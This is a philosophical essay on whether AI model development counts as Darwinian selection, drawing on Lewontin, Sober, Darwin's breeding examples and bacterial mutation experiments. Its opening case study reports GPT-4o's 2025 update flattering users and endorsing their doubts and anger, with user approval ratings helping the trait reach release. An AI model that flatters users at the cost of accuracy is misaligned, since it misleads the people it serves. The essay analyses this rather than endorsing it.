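# Whether developer-directed change in AI counts as Darwinian selection

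## What is in dispute when AI development is called Darwinian?

Natural selection is Charles Darwin's explanation of how living things change and come to fit their surroundings. Individuals differ, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring take after their parents. AI models also change from one generation to the next. Engineers redesign them, and companies and customers keep some versions and drop others. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore describe AI development as Darwinian selection, while others reply that it is simply engineering.

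Both sides can cite the history of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. In spring 2025, OpenAI's engineers combined several candidate changes to GPT-4o into one new model and tested it on a small number of users. The users liked it, and OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April. Within days staff saw that the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and on 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI describes these events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025); sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying customers asked for it. When the company finally retired the model from ChatGPT, OpenAI (2026) wrote that these customers' feedback, including their liking for the model's warmth, had "directly shaped"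 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Part of this is plainly design, since people at OpenAI decided what to change and how. Part of it looks like selection, since one version was kept over another and passed a trait on to its successors. The sycophancy is harder to classify because nobody designed it, and test users' approval helped it reach release.

### How a chat model is made and replaced

A chat model is a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces in response to its input. In pretraining, a program adjusts these numbers in small steps until the model is good at predicting how passages from a huge collection of writing continue. Some people regard this method, called gradient descent, as a kind of selection in its own right. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

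Developers then fine-tune the base model on examples of ideal responses. According to OpenAI, people write some of these examples and existing models write others, so a newer model can be trained partly on an older model's output. Next, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals rates the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The developers choose the signals and their weights. OpenAI's signals include measures of correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

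The resulting model is a candidate that has to pass tests. Some are fixed sets of questions, and others are sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use. In an A/B test, the company gives the candidate to a small group of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the current model. In April 2025, OpenAI got conflicting results from these tests. The results from the question sets and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and no pre-launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well to it, and later called that the wrong decision.

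After release, the model runs as many identical copies, and its developers keep changing it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Some versions last only days. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, within a week because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Developers usually have a replacement ready when they retire a model. When GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. One of these was GPT-5.3 Instant, and OpenAI wrote that its tone and conversational flow directly reflected user feedback.

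A model can succeed by having many copies in use or by influencing later models, and it may do one without the other. By January 2026 only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but the models that replaced it had taken on its warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter for *Fortune*, described the remaining users as in revolt over GPT-4o's retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold. Anyone counting a model's "offspring" has to decide which kind of success to count.

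### Lewontin's conditions

Biologists have a standard account of what natural selection requires. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. The different types survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness, or reproductive success, is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while these principles hold. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea.

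Lewontin restated his 1970 conditions for natural selection in 1985, in a version that Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. The main difference is that the 1970 version required success itself to be heritable, while the 1985 version requires offspring to share traits with their parents more than with unrelated individuals. The later version is easier to apply to AI, because one can check whether GPT-5.1 resembles GPT-4o in tone, whereas showing that popularity is heritable would take a record of many models and their descendants. Change that results from variation, differences in the number of successors, and resemblance between successors and predecessors is natural selection in the minimal sense.

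Lewontin deliberately made the conditions undemanding. Inheritance may be genetic or cultural. He did not specify why one type should leave more successors than another, and he did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are undergoing selection if one divides faster. By the same reasoning, one family of models could gain on another while both gained users. Godfrey-Smith points out that neither Darwin's summary nor Lewontin's requires new variants to arise at random, and that selection can work when variants tend in some direction, "perhaps even toward useful traits". The conditions therefore don't restrict where variation comes from or what does the selecting. A hard frost can select among variants, and on the face of it so can a product manager reading the results of an A/B test.

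Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee change, though Lewontin claimed it did. Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample with two large individuals and two small ones. The large pair leave three offspring and the small pair leave one, but one of the large pair's offspring is small, so the next generation again has two large and two small members. Size varied and was imperfectly inherited, and the large individuals reproduced more, but the population stayed the same because the pattern of inheritance offset the difference in reproduction. An AI company could produce the same result if customers favoured its warmer models while its engineers made each successor a little cooler than the model before. Showing that selection is present therefore does not establish how much of the change, if any, it accounts for.

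### Selection for and selection of

Selection can also spread traits that do not contribute to success. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason.

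His illustration is a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque 2016) describes it as four stacked platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. Balls of various sizes and colours start at the top, and after a good shake only the smallest, which happen to be green, have reached the lowest level. The toy selects for smallness, and there is selection of green. Colour has no effect on which balls fall, since a small red ball would have fallen through and a large green one would have stuck. Luque objects that the toy makes selection look like a filter, when a type can also take over just by multiplying faster, with no type being held back. The objection is fair, because the toy shows sorting but not copying, but the distinction between a property that causes selection and one that merely accompanies it still holds.

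The April 2025 update shows how hard the distinction can be to draw in practice. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, and it thinks these ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. If people pressed thumbs-up because an answer flattered them, there was selection for flattery. But OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, suggests another possibility when it says that attempts to be useful or supportive "can have unintended side effects". People may have rewarded support, and flattery came with it, as green came with smallness. The evidence OpenAI published does not show which happened, since the update combined several changes and the A/B test compared whole models. Finding out would require varying the flattery while holding the helpfulness fixed.

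No one at OpenAI wanted a model that flatters in either case. Selection for a trait requires that the trait cause success, but not that the people doing the selecting have it in mind or even notice it.

### The objection from design

Those who reject the Darwinian description usually begin from the fact that people are in charge throughout. As a list of premises, the objection runs:

1. Developers produce the variation on purpose.
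2. Developers choose which variants survive.
3. A process with both features is engineering.
4. So AI development is not Darwinian selection.

The last step needs the extra assumption that nothing can be both engineering and Darwinian selection. This is not obvious, since animal breeders choose which of their animals reproduce, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* introduces selection by nature by comparing it to breeding.

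The first two premises fit the GPT-4o case fairly well, and I would not put much weight on the exceptions. OpenAI's engineers chose every change in the update, so the variation was directed, in the sense that new variants were more likely to arise where somebody expected them to help. But each change had looked beneficial alone, and the trouble seems to have come from the combination, which nobody had intended. The company also made the decision to launch, but it did so because test users responded well, and it later revived GPT-4o because customers asked. A defender of the objection can answer that OpenAI could have decided otherwise every time, and that it overruled its test users' earlier verdict when it rolled the update back.

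If both premises are true, someone who accepts the conclusion may still be denying any of three things, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The most literal objection is that AI development doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions at all. This has little support, because the conditions don't restrict where variation comes from or what does the selecting. A critic would do better to ask whether models reproduce. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith separates processes in which successful variants spread by reproducing from processes in which a central mechanism registers a success and generates more of the same. Trial-and-error learning is the second kind, since a successful action does not itself produce further actions. GPT-4o's warmth seems to have spread in much this way, as OpenAI noted what customers liked and built it into the next model. Training a new model on an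 old one's answers is closer to copying. Godfrey-Smith suspects that cultural change mixes the two modes, and AI development may too. Even critics of the Darwinian description can concede that AI development meets the minimal conditions, as Boudry and Friederich do in *The Selfish Machine?*.

A more interesting denial grants that selection may occur but holds that the models are good because of the engineers. It rests on an old complaint by the botanist Hugo de Vries that a change must exist before anything can select it. Godfrey-Smith restates the issue by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. A distribution explanation takes a set of variants as given and accounts for how common each one is. An origin explanation accounts for why there are any individuals of a certain kind at all. Nearly everyone agrees that selection can explain distributions, but Sober doubted that it could do much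 more. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, reports that Sober argued selection cannot explain why any individual organism has the traits it has.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that selection helps to explain how new kinds arise in a population. Suppose a genetic background needs only one more mutation to produce an eye. While that background is rare, the mutation has to occur in one of a few individuals. If selection makes the background common, the mutation can occur in many more individuals, and an eye becomes far more likely. The argument is convincing for eyes largely because mutation alone has almost no chance of producing one. An engineer who understands a problem may have a fair chance of solving it without selecting among variants. Design could then explain most of the result even if all of Lewontin's conditions held. How much it explains depends on how well engineers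 can foresee the effects of their changes.

Finally, the objector may accept that selection plays a role but deny that its products will resemble those of wild evolution, where selection is blind in the sense that no agent chooses which variants leave successors. This version of the objection has practical stakes because the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued from natural selection that AI systems will become selfish. Boudry and Friederich reject that inference because foresighted people can select for docility instead. Calling the process "Darwinian" doesn't settle this disagreement, since two processes could both meet the minimal conditions and still favour very different traits. Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree, which depends on such things as whether new variation is undirected and whether small improvements can accumulate. The sycophantic GPT-4o fits neither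 expectation neatly, because flattering users is very different from a drive for self-preservation, but the people in charge did not set out to produce it either.

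## Is selective breeding a kind of natural selection?

In artificial selection, breeders choose which animals reproduce, usually with some purpose, and they have greatly changed dogs, sheep and pigeons this way. Artificial selection meets Lewontin's conditions, so it is natural selection in the minimal sense, though it is not blind, because somebody chooses. The dispute is over whether that difference keeps breeding from revealing much about evolution in the wild. Darwin thought breeding was still informative, but Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at the idea of natural selection independently, thought it revealed little.

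### From the sheep pen to the wild

Darwin distinguished three kinds of selection in *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his *Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868). In methodical selection, a breeder tries to change a breed to fit a standard fixed in advance. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value most and destroy those they value least, without any thought of altering the breed. In natural selection, the individuals best suited to their conditions generally survive and reproduce, whether or not people are involved.

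The sheep farmers of Saxony practised methodical selection. *The Origin of Species* (1859) describes how they placed each merino sheep on a table and studied it as a connoisseur studies a picture. They did this three times, some months apart, and bred only from the best, which gave them the fine wool they wanted. English poultry judges could be just as effective. After they ruled that the comb of the Spanish cock should stand upright, all good birds had upright combs within four or five years.

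Darwin thought unconscious selection mattered more for his argument. A man who keeps pointers tries to own good dogs and breeds from his best, but he neither wishes nor expects to change the breed permanently. Darwin was sure that this habit, continued for centuries, would change it anyway. His example was two flocks of Leicester sheep, one owned by a Mr Buckley and the other by a Mr Burgess. Both flocks descended from Robert Bakewell's stock, and neither owner had brought in other blood for over fifty years. The flocks still came to look like different varieties, which neither man could have expected or even wanted. Darwin attributed this to unconscious selection. Chance may also have contributed, because a few rams can father much of a small closed flock, and we cannot tell from the sheep's appearance how much each cause contributed.

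The boundary between methodical and unconscious selection is not sharp. A breeder may intend to preserve a pigeon's unusual tail without imagining what it will become after a hundred generations. The boundary between unconscious and natural selection is also unclear. Darwin argued that even people who never thought about heredity would save their most useful animals in a famine, and that those animals would leave more offspring. He relied partly on unreliable second-hand stories about the people of Tierra del Fuego, but his reasoning does not depend on them. Burnett (2009), in *Savage selection*, uses Darwin's remarks about such peoples to question whether his argument is really an analogy. Animals in these societies often had to find their own food as well, so natural selection could act on them even while people owned them.

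In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin illustrates natural selection in the wild with an imaginary population of wolves. Suppose that deer become more common, or other prey scarcer, at the time of year when wolves are hungriest. The swiftest and slimmest wolves then have the best chance of surviving, and over time the population becomes faster. Darwin saw no more reason to doubt this than to doubt that people can make greyhounds faster, either deliberately or just by each trying to keep the best dogs. Speed helps both animals leave offspring, greyhounds because their owners like speed and wolves because it helps them catch deer.

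### Wallace's objection

In *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type* (1858), published a year before the *Origin*, Wallace argued that domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones. He was rejecting an assumption behind an argument against evolution. Naturalists who believed that species never change had pointed out that domestic varieties tend to return to the parental form when left alone, and they assumed that wild varieties do the same.

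Wallace observed that a wild animal needs all its senses and muscles to find food and escape its enemies, so any improvement in them is useful at once. A domestic animal is fed and guarded by people, so it gains nothing from greater strength and isn't harmed by weaknesses that would kill a wild animal. Wallace thought that short-legged sheep, pouter pigeons and poodles could never have arisen in nature, because the first step towards them would have been fatal. He thought that such breeds, if released on the pampas, would die out or return to something near the wild type. He concluded that what applies to domestic animals is "almost sure not to apply" to wild ones.

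Wallace was right that people preserve animals that would fail without them, but he was wrong to write that all variations in domestic animals have an equal chance of continuing. A shepherd who kills the black lambs, for example, makes black wool less likely to continue in the flock. The historian Peter Bowler comments that Wallace saw no link between his mechanism and what breeders do. On Bowler's reading, Wallace was thinking of competition between whole varieties, meaning distinct local populations, whereas Darwin was thinking of competition between individuals in the same population. Breeding is a much closer model for Darwin's idea, since a breeder picks individuals.

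Darwin relied on breeders for several reasons, and pigeons supplied much of the evidence. He thought an ornithologist who took the domestic breeds for wild birds would classify at least twenty as separate species, yet he was convinced they all descended from the rock pigeon. In one experiment, he crossed white fantails with black barbs and then crossed their mottled offspring with one another. One grandchild was as blue as a wild rock pigeon, with the same white rump and barred tail. If so many breeds came from one species, small inherited differences can accumulate into differences as large as those between species.

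In Darwin's account, competition to survive takes the place of the breeder. Many more individuals are born than can survive, so any advantage, however slight, improves an animal's chances of living to reproduce. He expected selection in the wild to accomplish more than breeders had, because it has had far more time and can affect internal organs that no breeder sees. Ruse (2013), in *The Analogy between Artificial and Natural Selection*, quotes Darwin's description of breeding as "an experiment on a gigantic scale". Such an experiment can show that selection is capable of producing large changes, but Darwin needed other evidence to show that it produced the differences between wild species.

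Darwin and Wallace were partly arguing about different claims. Wallace's objection was about which traits survive, and he had a good case. Darwin needed only to show that small differences add up when they are consistently selected. A poodle can be evidence for that even though it would not survive long in the wild.

The comparison has another weakness that is harder to dismiss. According to Gibson (2025), Darwin faced the problem that nature had no plausible counterpart to a breeder's strict control over reproduction, and it was unclear that selection could make new species even with unlimited time. Darwin knew how much that control mattered. He noted that pigeons can be mated for life, which lets a fancier keep many breeds pure in one aviary, while cats roam at night and cannot be matched, so distinct breeds of cat were rare. In the wild, interbreeding can also blend two diverging lines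 back together. This is a serious problem for using breeding to explain how one species splits into two, but less of a problem for explaining how a single population changes, because greyhounds and wolves can each become faster without splitting into two species.

### Analogy or identity

Historians and philosophers still disagree about how Darwin's comparison works. Radick, Hodge and White (2021), in *Darwin's Argument by Analogy*, treat an analogy between farm and nature as central to his case, and point out that he chose the name "natural selection" to draw attention to it. They link his reasoning to a tradition of analogical argument that began in ancient Greece, where an analogy was originally a proportion, such as 2 is to 4 as 3 is to 6. Here, the breeder's selection is to domestic breeds as natural selection is to wild species. A farmer and a shortage of food need not resemble each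 other for the proportion to hold, as long as each is related to its products in the same way. Darwin could then argue that a more powerful cause should have larger effects, and he did ask what nature could achieve if people had achieved so much.

Sterrett (2002), in *Darwin's analogy between artificial and natural selection*, pairs methodical selection with the principle of divergence, by which related forms grow less alike, and unconscious selection with the principle of extinction. The pairing makes sense because fanciers with different standards make breeds diverge, while people who merely keep the animals they like best can let an old breed disappear without deciding to end it. Darwin mentions the wolf-dog, a relative of the greyhound, as a breed that died out. If Sterrett is right, unconscious selection was more to Darwin than an intermediate step between methodical and natural selection.

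Others think "analogy" is too weak a word. *Artificial vs. Natural Selection*, from the NCSE, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, calls the two "different forms of the same process". It starts from conditions like Lewontin's and argues that the only difference is whether people or natural causes make some variants more successful than others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view a more general basis in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) by describing natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure that gives the same kind of result whatever material it runs on. On this view, a breeder is one more part of an animal's surroundings that affects how many offspring the animal leaves.

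These readings are more compatible than they look. In 1859 Darwin had to persuade readers that natural selection existed, and an analogy with something familiar was a reasonable way to do it. The analogy doesn't settle whether the two processes belong to one class, since people also draw analogies between members of the same class, as doctors do when they use one epidemic to predict the course of another. However, the NCSE's phrase "only difference" leaves out a good deal, because breeding and life in the wild can favour very different animals, as Wallace saw.

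### Does the breeder's mind make the difference?

Wallace had no doubts about the process of natural selection, but he thought the word "selection" was misleading because it suggests somebody who selects. In 1866 he wrote to Darwin recommending Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead, explaining that nature exterminates the worst variations more than it picks out special ones.

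The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini went much further in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Their argument is about traits that always occur together. Fodor had earlier asked whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings. On snow, every white bear also matches, so counting the survivors can't show which trait was selected for. A breeder can settle such a question by having one of the traits in mind, but nature has no mind. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini considered whether general laws about which traits win over others could settle it instead, but they thought a trait's value depends too heavily on circumstances for such laws to exist. They concluded that nothing determines which of the two traits natural selection was for, and that the theory therefore cannot explain why animals have the traits they have.

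Elliott Sober had already answered an earlier version of this argument in his 2008 paper on Fodor. He argued that selection is for whichever trait causes success, as size does in the toy with the green balls, and that a trait can cause success without anyone intending it to. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar reply in *Misunderstanding Darwin* (2010), arguing that traits that occur together can be distinguished by their different effects. For instance, a white bear on dark rock is still white but no longer matches its background. If seals spot it sooner there, then the bear's match with the snow, rather than its whiteness, helps it hunt on snow.

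The reply is convincing. In practice, it can be difficult to find or create situations that separate two traits, as it was with flattery and helpfulness in the GPT-4o update. That difficulty limits what people know, but it does not mean there is nothing to know. In some cases, two descriptions may refer to the same cause, which leaves a mind nothing further to choose between.

Even if the argument were sound, it would put the boundary in the wrong place for anyone who wanted to separate artificial from natural selection. Buckley and Burgess did not intend the differences that developed between their flocks. The pointer's owner wants a good dog, but that wish does not specify which features will become common. The argument would therefore group unconscious selection with natural selection, even though people do the selecting.

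Even a methodical breeder's intentions do not determine which traits she gets. A farmer who wants hardy sheep and judges hardiness by size will get bigger sheep, but they will be hardier only if size and hardiness are correlated. She chooses sheep for the trait she responds to, which may not be the one she has in mind. At most, then, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument would single out breeders who respond to exactly the trait they intend. And because the argument is about explanation, it gives no reason to deny that some variants leave more offspring than others, whether in a flock or in the wild.

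### How much intention did domestication need?

Darwin's examples mostly come from people who already kept animals and knew that like tends to produce like. The origin of domestic species is a harder test of how much foresight selection by people requires, because it may have begun with very little. *Artificial selection is not Intelligent Design* (2024), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, describes inadvertent selection among the first domesticated animals. People ate the wildest ones or chased them away, and others escaped. This left the calmer animals to breed, even if nobody was trying to produce a calm breed.

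David Rindos applied the same thinking to crops in *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984). He treated people and plants as coevolving, each changing in response to the other. People who gather wild plants scatter some of the seeds and protect some of the places where the plants grow. Plants that do well under this treatment become more common and feed more people, who then spread them further. This process can continue without anyone foreseeing agriculture. Leaf-cutting ants, for example, cultivate fungus for food, presumably without ever having planned to. Rindos's account shows that agriculture could have started without foresight, but not that the first farmers lacked it. People who depended on plants for food may well have noticed which seeds gave the best harvest.

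In *Archaeological data reveal slow rates of evolution during plant domestication* (2011), Michael Purugganan and Dorian Fuller used archaeological material from 60 sites to measure how quickly 11 crop species changed. They studied seed size and the loss of shattering. Wild cereals spread their seed by shattering, or dropping their ripe grain. But when people harvest whole ears and sow part of the crop, plants that keep their grain contribute more to the next sowing. Harvesting can therefore spread this trait without anyone choosing it.

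Purugganan and Fuller found that crop traits changed during domestication at rates similar to, or significantly lower than, those measured in wild species under natural selection. Many researchers had assumed that early farmers selected strongly and that change was rapid. Purugganan and Fuller took the slower rates as a sign that unconscious selection may have driven domestication. The evidence fits that view, but deliberate selection could also produce a slow average rate. Farmers may have chosen seed deliberately but inconsistently, or kept collecting wild plants that diluted the result. An average over thousands of years can also hide short bursts of change and reversals.

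Breeders with a definite aim have worked faster. Darwin reports that a Mr Tollet, who wanted more cheese from his cows, regularly tested their milk and bred from the offspring of good milkers. In eight years he raised the yield by a third. Darwin expected methodical selection to give much quicker results than unconscious selection, but he saw little other difference between them.

If people can change a species without meaning to, intention is a poor test of whether a species is domesticated. Biologists have not agreed on a better one. Kosovsky and colleagues complained in 2026 that domestication is too important to be treated mainly as a matter of formal definition. They also objected that a recent proposal by the archaeobotanist Robert Spengler and colleagues erases the distinction between domesticated species and synanthropic ones, which live alongside people but count as wild. In *Response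 to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) answer that science needs defined terms, but accept that the point about synanthropic species is largely correct.

Most of Spengler and Oliveira's reply is about a rival definition by the geneticist Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2025), who describe domestication as evolution resulting from an interaction between humans and another species. Both groups reject definitions based on human control or usefulness to people. Lord and colleagues ask whether a population can sustain itself outside the environments people create. Horses can, so they are not domestic by this test. Spengler and Oliveira instead emphasise inherited traits, which archaeologists identify by comparing domesticated plants and animals with their wild ancestors.

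Spengler and colleagues' best objection is to defining domestication by whether a population can live without people. Spengler often saw cats living in the forests of upstate New York when he was growing up, but a feral cat would be a rare sight there now that coyotes have multiplied. Under this definition, conservation work that brings back predators makes cats more domesticated even though the cats have not changed, which is an awkward result for a definition of an evolutionary process. Lord and colleagues warn that one cannot use a list of typical domestic traits to decide which populations are domestic and then use those populations to test the list. Comparing ancestors with descendants partly solves this problem, provided that the ancestors left remains. Anyone who calls AI models domesticated because people control their reproduction is using the kind of definition that both groups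 reject for plants and animals.

### What foresight changes

A selector who can think ahead can choose a criterion that has nothing to do with what is good for the animal. Darwin repeats a report that among the best short-beaked tumbler pigeons, more chicks die in the egg than can get out, so fanciers help them hatch. In the wild, such a beak could become common only if the chicks could break the shell or the shell became thinner. Boudry and Friederich rely on the selector's freedom to choose the criterion in their reply to Hendrycks about docility.

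People can select only for traits they have some way of judging. Darwin thought breeders were limited to external and visible features, which is one reason breeding has side effects. Tollet's milk tests show that measurement can let breeders select for traits they can't see, but only the traits they measure. In the wild, selection can act on any trait that affects survival or reproduction, whether or not anyone could detect it.

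Foresight also allows people to keep a criterion constant. A Mr Wicking could pursue the same goal for the thirteen years it took him to put a clean white head on an almond tumbler pigeon, whereas the traits that natural selection favours in wolves can change with the supply of deer. But people can also change their standards suddenly, for reasons that have nothing to do with the animals. Judges who had once ordered that Polish cocks should have no comb could have ordered the reverse, and Darwin expected unconscious selection to work faster or slower as breeds went in and out of fashion.

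The largest difference between selective breeding and natural selection is probably that breeders can plan across generations. A breeder may cross two good breeds, accept a mixed and disappointing litter, and select among its descendants for years because she expects the combination to be worth having. Natural selection cannot favour an animal today because its great-grandchildren will be useful. But breeders cannot always achieve the result they want or foresee the one they get. According to *The Origin of Species*, Sir John Sebright tried to create a breed midway between two very different ones and failed. The fantail has thirty or even forty tail feathers where other pigeons have twelve or fourteen, and Darwin was sure that whoever first favoured a slightly larger tail never imagined the result.

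None of this alters the arithmetic of reproduction. Suppose that a population contains two types, A and B, and that offspring are always of the same type as their parents. Let $p$ be the proportion of type A, and let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the average numbers of offspring that the two types leave. The proportion of type A in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{p\,w_A}{p\,w_A + (1-p)\,w_B}$$

If type A starts at 10% and leaves three offspring for every two left by type B, it rises to about 14% after one generation, 20% after two and 27% after three. The formula has no term for why A leaves more. A breeder's foresight can change $w_A$ and $w_B$, keep them steady or reverse them, and it can influence which types exist in the first place, but those values and the starting proportions are all the formula needs to give the later proportions. Darwin compared hawks with shepherds. People in parts of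 Europe were warned not to keep white pigeons, because hawks hunt by sight and take the conspicuous birds. Similarly, the owner of a white flock destroys every lamb with a trace of black. The shepherd is deliberately selecting for colour and the hawk is not, but if they remove the same proportion of each generation, the colour they remove declines at the same rate.

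## Can selection work on variation that is directed?

Selection by a hawk or a shepherd can change how common each colour is in a flock, but it does not create the colours. New colours arise by mutation, a change in an organism's DNA, which biologists say is random. Engineers' changes to an AI model are not random in the same way, because the engineers usually expect them to help. Lewontin's conditions for selection do not require random variation, so this difference alone does not show that AI development is not selection. Some bacteria, for example, acquire a defence against viruses because a virus has attacked them, and then pass it on. Selection can act on variation of this kind, but it may then explain less of the result.

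### What "random" means

Random mutations have causes, such as radiation and certain chemicals, and some mutations are much more likely than others. Cytosine, one of the four units of the DNA code, is chemically unstable, so stretches of DNA that contain a lot of it mutate more often. *What is mutation?* quotes a passage in which Darwin wrote that "chance" was "a wholly incorrect expression" for the origin of variations, and that it served only to admit ignorance of their causes.

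Biologists deny that a mutation is more likely to occur because it would help the organism. A sudden rise in temperature, for example, can increase an organism's mutation rate just when new variants would be most useful. But the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson pointed out in 1953 that the mutations heat causes have no particular connection with heat tolerance.

Merlin (2010), in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*, turns this idea into a definition. She calls a mutation directed if and only if it meets two conditions:

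1. It is more probable in an environment where it is beneficial than in one where it is harmful or neutral.
2. In the environment where it is beneficial, it is clearly more probable than harmful or neutral mutations.

Merlin calls a mutation that fails either condition a matter of evolutionary chance. Her hardest case comes from Wright and colleagues, who studied bacteria that could not make leucine, a nutrient they needed. When the researchers starved the bacteria of leucine, the genes for making it mutated more often, which raised the chance of a repair. That satisfies the first condition. Merlin thinks the extra mutations are probably a by-product, because starvation switches those genes on, which exposes the DNA to damage. This process makes a repair no more likely than further damage, so the second condition fails. Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb still call such mutations non-random, because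 they arise when and where the organism needs them. They and Merlin mostly agree about what happens in the cell, but disagree about how much bias counts as direction.

Razeto-Barry and Vecchi (2013), in *Mutational Lamarckism and the Modern Synthesis view of mutational randomness*, argue that biologists should define random mutation by conditional independence. Two things are conditionally independent if, once a third is known, learning about one gives no further information about the other. In Simpson's example, mutations for heat tolerance may well be more common in hot conditions, where they are useful, simply because all mutations are more common there. But someone who already knows the temperature has no further reason to expect a mutation just because it would help. An engineer, by contrast, often makes a change because it would help.

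Merlin's second condition is too strict for comparing engineers with mutation. An engineer whose changes succeed one time in ten may be doing far better than chance, but Merlin's definition would not count her changes as directed, because most of them fail. It is more useful here to call variation directed whenever variants are more likely to arise because they would be useful, and then to ask how much more likely.

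### Luria and Delbrück's test

By the 1930s, biologists generally assumed that mutation was random in this sense, but according to Merlin they had no experimental evidence for it. The first evidence came from bacteria. When a virus attacks a culture of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, it kills nearly all the cells. A few survive, and their descendants are resistant to that virus. In *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943), Luria and Delbrück tested whether the virus had caused the resistance.

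They compared two hypotheses. According to the mutation hypothesis, some bacteria had become resistant before the virus arrived, and the virus merely killed the others. According to the acquired immunity hypothesis, every bacterium had the same small chance of surviving exposure to the virus, and the survivors became immune and passed their immunity on. The two were hard to tell apart because, at the time, the only way to identify a resistant bacterium was to expose it to the virus.

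Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, and measured how much the number of survivors varied between them. If the virus causes resistance, the survivors are a random sample of each culture. Their numbers should then follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events. In this distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean.

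The mutation hypothesis predicts much more variation between cultures, because a resistant bacterium multiplies along with the rest. If a bacterium mutates $g$ generations before the test, it leaves about $2^g$ resistant descendants, so a mutation ten generations back leaves about 1,000. Early mutations are rare because there are few bacteria to mutate. Most cultures should therefore contain few resistant bacteria, and an occasional culture should contain a great many. Luria and Delbrück compared this with a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player puts in but occasionally pays a jackpot.

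Luria and Delbrück first checked that their counting method was not producing large differences. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15, as expected from random sampling. When they took one sample from each of 20 separate cultures, the mean was 11.35 and the variance was 694, whereas acquired immunity would have given a variance of about 11. Eleven of those samples had no resistant colonies, and one had 107.

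The same method let them estimate how often the mutation occurs. If cultures undergo an average of $m$ mutations each, the proportion with none should be

$$p_0 = e^{-m}$$

In one experiment, 29 of 87 cultures, or one third, had no resistant bacteria, which gives $m \approx 1.1$. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so Luria and Delbrück calculated a rate of roughly three mutations per billion bacteria per division. The numbers of resistant bacteria varied even more than their theory predicted. Still, the virus could hardly have caused resistance that had already been spreading through families of bacteria. They concluded that resistance arose independently of the virus in this case, and left open whether the same was true of other mutations.

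### The claim that bacteria direct their mutations

In *The origin of mutants* (1988), Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller argued that the 1943 experiment could not have detected directed mutation even if bacteria were capable of it. The virus killed sensitive bacteria quickly, and later research had found that resistance appears only several generations after the DNA changes, so a bacterium that responded to the virus with the right mutation would still have died.

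A fairer test needed a mutation that takes effect at once and conditions that leave the other bacteria alive. Cairns and his colleagues spread *E. coli* that could not digest lactose on plates where they needed lactose to grow. The plates had an average of 20 colonies of lactose-digesting mutants after two days and gained about eight more each day. When the researchers added the lactose one or three days late, the colonies appeared late by the same number of days. The late mutants seemed to accumulate only when the ability to digest lactose was useful.

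The bacteria might instead have been growing slowly on the lactose, in which case they would have kept producing mutants of every kind. To test this, Cairns and his colleagues looked for mutants resistant to valine, a trait that was no help on these plates, and found that their numbers did not rise. They suggested that cells may have ways of "choosing which mutations will occur". They also called their experiments rather ambiguous and thought the issue too important for a few such experiments to settle.

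Most later work used a different strain, which Cairns and Patricia Foster had studied in 1991 and whose faulty lactose gene still worked slightly. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* (Koonin and Wolf, 2009) reports that more thorough studies, including some by Cairns and Foster, showed that lactose was not specifically causing the mutations that let bacteria use it. *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) adds that many useless mutations also occur, which we would not expect if the bacteria were choosing their mutations.

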